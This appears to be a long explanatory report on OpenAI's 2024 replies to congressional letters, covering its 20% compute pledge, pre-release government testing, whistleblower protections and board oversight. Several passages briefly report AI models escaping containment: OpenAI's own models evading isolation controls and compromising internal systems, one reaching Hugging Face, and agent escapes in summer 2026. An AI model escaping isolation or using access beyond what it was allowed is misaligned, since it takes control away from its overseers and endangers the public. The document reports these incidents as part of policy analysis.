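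Some of the senators' questions were easy to answer. In question 7, they cited the Washington Post's report on GPT-4o in a footnote but asked only whether OpenAI lets independent experts test its systems before release. OpenAI could truthfully say yes even if the experts had too little time or executives had already set the launch date. The twelve questions don't cover how long the GPT-4o tests took or whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. The senators listed governance first among the things the public must be able to trust, but they asked about it only in part of question 8.

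The law firm Orrick (2024) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent OpenAI another letter in August. They asked how its safety processes had changed after a rushed release. They also asked about the integrity line and what OpenAI had told the senators about non-disparagement. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for OpenAI whistleblowers, had already told the Washington Post that the senators' requests were "not sufficient" and that Congress should hold hearings and investigate.

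### The promise of 20 percent

Kwon answered yes to the senators' first question, which looks like the simplest of the twelve. But the senators and OpenAI described different promises, and neither matches the original.

OpenAI made the original pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, an announcement of July 5, 2023. It was setting up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to find ways to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" ("compute" means computing power), and that it would do so over four years to solve "the problem of superintelligence alignment." It called the new team its main research bet but expected "many teams to contribute."

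OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing power, a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023. The company could spread its use over four years, and the purpose was to control future superintelligent systems.

People began shortening the pledge almost at once. In July 2023, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described the new team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute." Even Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A year later the senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety." Their version made the promise much bigger by leaving out the fixed amount and the four years. It was also easier to keep, because research on AI safety in general would count,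 not just superintelligence alignment.

The fixed amount matters because AI companies grow fast. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power by mid-2023, uses 100 units in the first year of its promise, and doubles its use every year after that. The figures below are invented.

| Year | All computing power used | A fifth of the original 100 units, spread over four years | A fifth of the original level, every year | A fifth of everything |
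|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 400 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 800 | 5 | 20 | 160 |
| Total | 1,500 | 20 | 80 | 300 |
| Share of total | 100% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 20% |

Under the senators' wording, the company must give safety research 300 units. Under the narrowest reading of the original, it must give 20, and by the fourth year the yearly amount is well under 1 percent of what the company uses. The middle reading is possible because "compute we've secured" could mean a stock of chips that keep running rather than a quantity to use up. The company could also leave nearly all of the work to the final year, since the announcement set no schedule.

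*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. One said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of it at the end. All agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers set computing budgets every quarter and routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

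Leike publicly backed up part of this when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Days later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not give the work the priority it had announced, but weaker evidence that it broke the promise as written, because the team lasted less than a year. At an even 5 percent a year, the team would have been due only about 4 percent by then, rather than the full 20 percent.

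Kwon gave another interpretation of the promise in his reply. He wrote that OpenAI had promised AI safety at least 20 percent of "the computing resources we had secured," spread over several years, and that the promise "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company." He said OpenAI continued to uphold it. The words "had secured" can be read as referring to the fixed amount, but Kwon did not point out that the senators had described a much larger commitment. Bloomberg's reporters took him to mean 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources. The next day, in a message that NDTV reproduced, Altman posted that the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company," without mentioning the 2023 limit.

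Stein-Perlman called the reply "straightforward gaslighting." He said everyone in and around OpenAI had understood the computing power to be for the Superalignment team. After rereading the announcement and finding its sentence about many teams contributing, he corrected himself, saying that OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to one team. He still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the promise by refusing the team's requests without giving it a plan, even if the literal wording required nothing before 2027. He also blamed the company for not correcting a widespread misunderstanding.

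The corrected criticism is stronger. OpenAI could fairly say that it had never promised the 20 percent to a single team. But it had much less basis for extending the promise to all safety work, because the announcement described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If that existing work counts toward the 20 percent, OpenAI may have promised little that it wasn't already doing. Mowshowitz made the same point more harshly and called the reply a lie. The evidence doesn't establish that, since Kwon may have sincerely believed a convenient interpretation of the company's promise.

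The wording of the question also helped OpenAI, because the senators asked for the actual percentage only if the company was not honoring its promise. Kwon said it was honoring the promise, so he did not have to give a number. He ignored the other follow-up question, which asked what steps OpenAI was taking.

About seven months of the four years remain as of December 2026, but the amount at stake has become small by OpenAI's standards. In January 2026, Senator Warren sent the company another letter, listing its commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, along with at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) put OpenAI's total commitments at nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those sums are for future purchases, so they can't be compared directly with what the company had in 2023, but they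 suggest much faster growth than in the invented example.

OpenAI has very likely kept its promise as Kwon reads it. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, describes monitoring the model's full working record, including its written reasoning, and that monitoring alone uses a lot of computing power. This does not show whether OpenAI has used a fifth of its 2023 computing power on controlling superintelligent systems. The company appears never to have published the size of that fifth or a running total, so outsiders cannot check the promise even on the reading most favorable to OpenAI.

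Days after Kwon's reply, John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who had taken charge of what remained of the Superalignment work, left for Anthropic. He said he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area." Schulman had no obvious need to include that in his farewell note, though people tend to be kind in such notes.

### What became of the other pledges

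Kwon made no commitment to give US agencies OpenAI's next model before release, but OpenAI later did more on this point than on any other. Altman posted on August 1 that the company was working on an agreement to give early access to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. Some headlines called this a pledge, and Mowshowitz objected that no agreement had been reached yet. On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to get access to their major new models before and after release.

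The senators deserve little of the credit for OpenAI's agreement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, because OpenAI was already negotiating it when it replied to them, and Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement on the same day without having received their letter. Jackson (2024) also notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

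Still, the arrangement continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and renegotiated both agreements. A spokesperson described them as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), which also covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 OpenAI said it would comply with a voluntary executive order on government review of models before release, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

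Later that month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and let only a small group of vetted partners use the model at first, as Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* described. The company gave the authorities details of those partners. Fortune (2026) linked the request to worries in Washington that criminals or hostile states might use the newest models for cyberattacks. The delay went further than the senators' 2024 request, which was for agencies to be able to look at a model before release.

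The public has learned less from this than the agencies have. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell which tests a model has to face or what counts as a bad result. Other governments' access to new models is also uncertain. The same month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

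Former employees could take part when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy OpenAI staff's shares in late 2024, according to Fortune (2024). If people offered more shares than SoftBank wanted, current employees came first, and each could sell up to $10 million of stock, while OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million. OpenAI therefore did not exclude its critics as a group. But giving current employees priority still leaves people a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company, which is the kind of pressure the senators had asked about.

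OpenAI also gave fuller accounts of its testing and security in later years. In written answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it described having experts attack its models before release, with help from outside organizations such as cybersecurity firms. For GPT-6 Astra, it listed stricter isolation of the model and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights. Encryption is a more specific answer to question 5 than anything Kwon offered in 2024, since a thief who copied a checkpoint would also need the key.

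These measures accompanied much more dangerous models, so they don't show that OpenAI's security improved relative to the risk. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2026 policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its own models had got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its internal research systems. The senators had asked about "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" stealing a model, and nobody in the 2024 exchange raised the possibility of an intrusion by one of OpenAI's own models.

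## The 2024 letters on employees' freedom to report risks

The five senators knew about the rushed GPT-4o tests in July 2024 because OpenAI employees had described them to the Washington Post. Outsiders can't tell by examining a released model whether the company spent a week or two months testing it, or whether executives had set the launch date before the results came in. Perhaps only management and the staff who ran the tests know.

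Employees had made this argument themselves that June in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," which Saunders (2024) later submitted to the Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. They wrote that AI companies hold much private information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They added that until governments oversee the companies effectively, "current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable." If they are right, a clause in an employment contract can keep Congress from learning about a danger.

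### Equity and silence

AI companies pay their staff partly in company equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) after a set period. In May 2024 Vox published OpenAI's exit agreements, which put departing employees' vested equity at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested equity and his freedom to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement because it would have bound him for life. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

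Normally, a company that wants to punish a former employee for speaking out has to sue and prove its case, but under OpenAI's terms the former employee would have had to fight to get the money back. Few people will risk most of their savings to make a criticism that might be mistaken, so terms like these probably suppress not only false warnings but also uncertain ones, some of which lawmakers would want to hear.

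OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said in July the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms," a statement reprinted in Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). In a reply to the five senators, Kwon also promised that the company would not cancel vested shares.

Both statements concern criticism and don't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement. A former employee whom OpenAI has released from non-disparagement can call the company reckless, but may still be unable to reveal the test result that would prove it, which lawmakers need more than the opinion.

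### The open letter and the SEC complaint

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements against criticizing the company over risks, and no retaliation through vested pay.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
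3. A culture of open criticism, so long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI's changes address the first principle most fully. Its anonymous "integrity line" meets part of the second, though the signatories also wanted a way to report to regulators and outside experts. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept because it lets an employee decide when the other channels have failed. The signatories limited it by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists.

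Some OpenAI employees had meanwhile turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In a complaint and a letter of July 1, 2024, to its chairman, Gary Gensler, they alleged that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. The SEC has no particular expertise in AI safety, but its rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to it. The employees could more easily show that the contracts were illegal than that hurrying a safety test was.

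### Senator Grassley's three requests

Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade. His staff spoke by phone with OpenAI's staff on July 19 and July 29, 2024, and asked for records. On August 1, Grassley (2024) put the request in a letter to Altman, with a deadline of August 15. He did not mention whether OpenAI had sent any records after the calls, but he would have had little reason to write if it had sent them all.

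He made three requests:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities? He wanted records showing which authority, what information, and whether OpenAI had permitted it.
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, on what basis and with what outcome?

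The first request is better designed than anything about employees in the five senators' letter, because a lawyer can read a contract and check whether it still contains the offending clause. Kwon had assured those senators a day earlier that OpenAI would not enforce most non-disparagement agreements, but that depends on the company's future conduct.

Grassley's second request is based on the assumption that employees had to ask permission before talking to the government, which is the practice he objected to. The number of times they asked would have been hard to interpret. Zero could mean that nobody had anything to report, that people were afraid to ask, or that they went to the authorities without asking. The full records might also have identified the employees who asked, so OpenAI would have had a fair reason to remove names.

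Grassley signed as ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, so OpenAI could ignore his requests without legal consequences. OpenAI's employment contracts also had little to do with the committee's work on the federal budget.

Neither Grassley nor OpenAI appears to have published a reply to the letter to Altman, though OpenAI may have answered privately. When Grassley's office promoted his whistleblower bill in 2025, it cited the letter as background and didn't mention a reply. The public has seen Wong's statement and Kwon's promises, but not the wording of the revised agreements. The public also doesn't know whether OpenAI ever refused an employee permission to go to a federal agency, or what the SEC did with the complaint.

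### An insider's testimony

William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 17, 2024. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get past the access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

Less than seven weeks earlier, Kwon had told senators that OpenAI restricted access to its models and used technical controls. Both accounts can be true. A company can have controls that its own engineers know how to get around, and OpenAI may have fixed the flaws before Kwon wrote. But only someone who had worked inside the system could have told the senators how weak the controls had once been.

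Saunders was less specific about testing. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the methods for finding dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and might miss such capabilities in later models. He had resigned because he no longer trusted the companies to make responsible decisions alone, so he was hardly neutral. But his account is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation in a newspaper, because he spoke under his own name at a formal hearing, where senators could question him and a deliberate lie would have been risky.

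He told the senators that insiders would need a clear point of contact and legal protection. He also wanted outside testing before and after release, with the results shared.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company doesn't ordinarily break the law by leaving a flaw in its access controls or releasing a model after a week of tests. Employees who report such risks may therefore not be protected.

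The United States has no single whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate for whistleblowers, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public only when government employees make them. Private employees rely on separate statutes, each covering particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, though New York's is an exception. If an OpenAI employee had warned a federal agency in advance that a model could break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face, it is unclear whether any statute would have stopped OpenAI from firing that person.

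Even a protected employee may struggle to prove retaliation. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues with concerns of their own may stay silent for fear of what would happen to them.

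Grassley's main response is U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which he introduced on May 15, 2025. Its five other sponsors are Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley and Schatz. In 2024, Schatz had led the five senators' letter and Hawley had been the senior Republican at Saunders's hearing. The bill would apply the "substantial and specific" danger test to AI workers in private companies. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that such a danger exists, and could report it inside the company or to the government.

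An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away, a restriction that would have mattered a great deal at OpenAI in 2024.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, already protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. It also requires frontier companies to publish safety information. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group the law protects. The new protections cover staff responsible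 for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who finds a flaw like the ones Saunders described might not qualify, and even a safety specialist would have to connect the flaw to a disaster on that scale.

A third approach came from the House on October 9, 2026. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Schakowsky's office, announced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. An employee who knew that a company had lied to the public about its safety tests would have a good claim to protection under such a bill, but one who knew only that the tests were poor probably would not.

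| Law or bill | Who it protects | What they can report | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing federal laws for private employees | Varies by statute | Particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former AI employees | Lawbreaking, or a "substantial and specific" danger | In a Senate committee |
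| FTC whistleblower bill | Current and former workers at companies the FTC regulates | Wrongdoing | Introduced in the House |

The Senate referred Grassley's bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day he introduced it, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an unofficial tracker, lists no action since. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so the amendment gives the protections their best chance of a vote.

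### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

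Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. Both men still worked at Anthropic and posted under their own names, which suggests the company was not trying to stop staff from discussing the danger in general terms.

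Calling both Coxon and Kokotajlo whistleblowers obscures differences between their cases. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he gave up money by resigning, not by refusing to keep quiet. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also still owned OpenAI equity, though his warning about both companies was unlikely to raise its value.

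Coxon, who had seen the technology closely, gave lawmakers a forecast and a credible report of what his colleagues believed. Saunders had told them about a particular weakness that somebody could have checked. A report like Saunders's would fit the "substantial and specific" test in Grassley's bill fairly well. The danger Coxon predicted is about as substantial as a danger can be, but his prediction isn't very specific.

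Politicians responded much more strongly to the forecast. The reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and drew in lawmakers who seldom push hard on AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI could kill all humans* (2026). Senators mostly used the warnings to argue for bills on AI development itself:

- Bernie Sanders cited "the very people building this technology" and promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
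- Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.
- Ted Cruz, a Republican, pointed to a bill on "catastrophic risks" that he was writing with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.
- Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

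Coxon was not responsible for all of this. Thune had said in July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while." Hawley wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack the day after Coxon's posts, but he attributed his investigation to "new, disturbing evidence," according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The September proposals included little protection for employees, although Grassley's bill had been pending for sixteen months and several of the same senators had sponsored it.

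One senior Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills by the end of the month.

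The companies moved faster than Congress. Within days, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Coxon's resignation and the escapes of AI agents that summer probably both added to the pressure, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed.

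### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some secrets, including details of their defenses against theft. A detailed report on how a model helped plan a biological attack could help an attacker, and rivals and foreign governments would like to know how the models work. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted much of this, and wanted staff to protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

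Internal reporting has advantages too. An engineer's manager can understand a technical warning and fix the fault the same day, while a senator's aide may need weeks to work out whether it matters. An employee who sees one alarming test result may not know that another team has already dealt with it, and an internal channel lets the company clear that up before a false story spreads.

All of this supports asking employees to report internally first. It does not justify taking away vested shares for criticism, since a person can criticize a company without revealing secrets. It is also a weak argument against reports to a government agency, which can keep technical details confidential. Grassley's bill accommodates the companies' legitimate concerns better than the companies might fear, because it protects reports to the government and inside the company and does not require anyone to publish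 trade secrets.

An internal channel also depends on the managers who receive the warnings. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report of September 29, 2026, in which OpenAI staff warned executives that the company was supervising its model tests too loosely, and the executives dismissed the warnings to keep to the release schedule. In that account, the employees had used the route that companies prefer, and the executives they warned were responsible for the schedule.

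## Questions about who controls AI companies

Employees who warn executives about a hurried launch depend on someone who can overrule those executives. In most companies only the board of directors can, and the shareholders who elect it usually want the product on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to weaken shareholder pressure. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Lawmakers have to judge whether anyone inside these companies can stop a profitable but unsafe decision.

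### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit subsidiary that ran the business. On November 17, 2023, four directors voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, with immediate effect, and the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to press reports that Warren and Trahan (2024) later cited in a letter to Altman, the directors also worried that OpenAI was selling its advances before it understood the consequences.

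Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

The directors had the legal power they needed, since investors could not outvote them, but they couldn't run a company whose staff refused to work for them. They had also explained so little that outsiders could not tell whether they were protecting the public or ending a quarrel with their chief executive. Control of an AI company therefore depends both on who has the formal power to say no and on whether they would keep their seats after using it.

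Investors reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control of OpenAI after the board fired Sam Altman, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. In 2024, the company began planning to end that control.

### The letter from Warren and Trahan

In a letter on August 8, 2024, Warren and Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked Altman how OpenAI protected whistleblowers and handled his conflicts of interest. They repeatedly quoted Kwon's July 31 reply to the five senators. They shared the letter exclusively with The Verge, which covered it in *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

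Their best example was a 2022 test in India, where Microsoft ran an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this at first and admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The case bears directly on control because OpenAI's most important partner went ahead without approval from the board responsible for such tests.

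Altman's investments are a less convincing argument about safety. He owned 7.6% of Reddit, whose shares rose 10.5% when OpenAI announced a deal to train its models on Reddit's content, adding $69 million to the value of his stake. He had also invested more than $1 million in Rain AI, a chip developer from which OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips. Warren and Trahan argued that such deals could strengthen his incentive to release products quickly, whatever the risk. More obviously, the deals gave him a reason to favor certain suppliers. That is a conflict of interest, but a poor choice of chip supplier poses little danger to the public if the chief executive is otherwise careful.

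The letter made five numbered requests, most of them with several parts, and set a deadline of August 22:

1. How many reports had the anonymous "integrity line" received, how many had reached the board, and had OpenAI punished anyone who used it?
2. Copies of every employee handbook since January 2022, and an answer on which document governs if the handbook and an employment contract conflict.
3. Copies of the messages in which OpenAI released staff from the non-disparagement terms of its exit agreements.
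4. A list of every occasion on which a product had bypassed safety protocols, and a flowchart of who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto.
5. The new conflicts policy, a list of the audit committee's investigations into Altman's conflicts, and whether anyone had required him to sell a holding or stay out of a decision.

These questions are harder to answer with generalities than most of the five senators' other questions, because they ask for documents and numbers. The flowchart was the best idea in the letter. If it had shown that Altman had the final say on releases, the nonprofit's oversight would have meant little for them.

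OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The subject of the fifth request came up again in May 2026, when the House Oversight Committee (2026) told Altman that it was investigating conflicts of interest in nonprofits' investments in startups, including whether such investments artificially inflate valuations. That inquiry is about protecting charitable money rather than safety, but the committee can issue subpoenas to pursue it.

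### What two attorneys general could demand

State officials got further than Congress on the question of control because OpenAI needed them not to object to its plans. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, the beneficiaries are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

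Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Fortune reported that more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, urged Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta to intervene. In 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of the new corporation.

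Bonta and Jennings then wrote to OpenAI's board on September 5, 2025, after news reports linked suicides to chatbot conversations. They wrote that the deaths had "rightly shaken the American public's confidence in OpenAI and this industry," as quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They wanted OpenAI to ensure safe deployment "proactively and transparently," and said their offices would require and enforce it. They also reminded the board that its restructuring plan was "subject to review," according to *Too Much Chatter?*, a law firm summary by Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025). Senators had also raised public confidence with OpenAI, but they had no pending transaction that they could delay.

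OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The table lists the main terms from Delaware's announcement and from the company's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025).

| What OpenAI agreed to | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them | This lasts only while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, which its own board may give up |
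| On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | The directors first have to recognize something, such as a launch date, as a safety issue |
| A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt releases | The nonprofit can change the committee's authority if it tells the attorney general first |
| Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors will not sit on the corporation's board | The other directors can sit on both boards and so supervise themselves |
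| California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission | The agreement gives California time to act but no explicit veto |
| Senior managers meet California's officials every quarter, and the corporation reports publicly every year on its mission | The meetings are private, and the corporation writes the report |

California can take a dispute over these terms to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement alone. Jennings had also hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal. No member of Congress who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 obtained anything comparable.

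Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed the outcome because a nonprofit "remains in control," according to his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025). Even some critics gave the attorneys general credit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and judged the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

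Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The firing of Altman in November 2023 appears to be a counterexample, though it was reversed in less than a week. Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had plainly been functioning as a for-profit since at least that month.

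The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the corporation. It plans to give away $25 billion for health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Much of its wealth is its stake in the corporation, so it loses money if its directors block a lucrative model.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Part of the flowchart that Warren and Trahan wanted is now public. In September 2024, about five weeks after their letter, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee with authority to delay launches, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Altman, who had sat on the earlier version, left, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. The other members at the time were Paul Nakasone, the former Sony lawyer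 Nicole Seligman, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to fire Altman and kept his seat.

The committee has strong powers on paper. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can demand fixes or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California also required a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security decisions. Kolter cannot join the corporation's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

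There is no documented case of the committee using its power to halt a release. The committee has the final say on new models, according to a TechCrunch report that Syzov (2026) published in Ukrainian. However, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's escapes by AI agents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, mentions the committee only as a body that receives important changes to the framework. It gives the advisory role on individual models to a separate Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but does not mention the committee.

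The committee may still be working well. If it privately sends a model back for more tests, the public will see only a later launch date, and executives who expect a refusal may not ask for approval at all. But outsiders can't tell an effective committee from one that approves everything, which is presumably why Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about the committee in September 2026.

Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board that month is modest evidence of the board's independence. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback while he worked at OpenAI, and later founded a research center on AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over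 the next year and 15% over the next three. OpenAI would be unlikely to choose him if it wanted a director who would approve whatever management proposed. However, he is only one member, and he asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results," which an appointment alone cannot provide.

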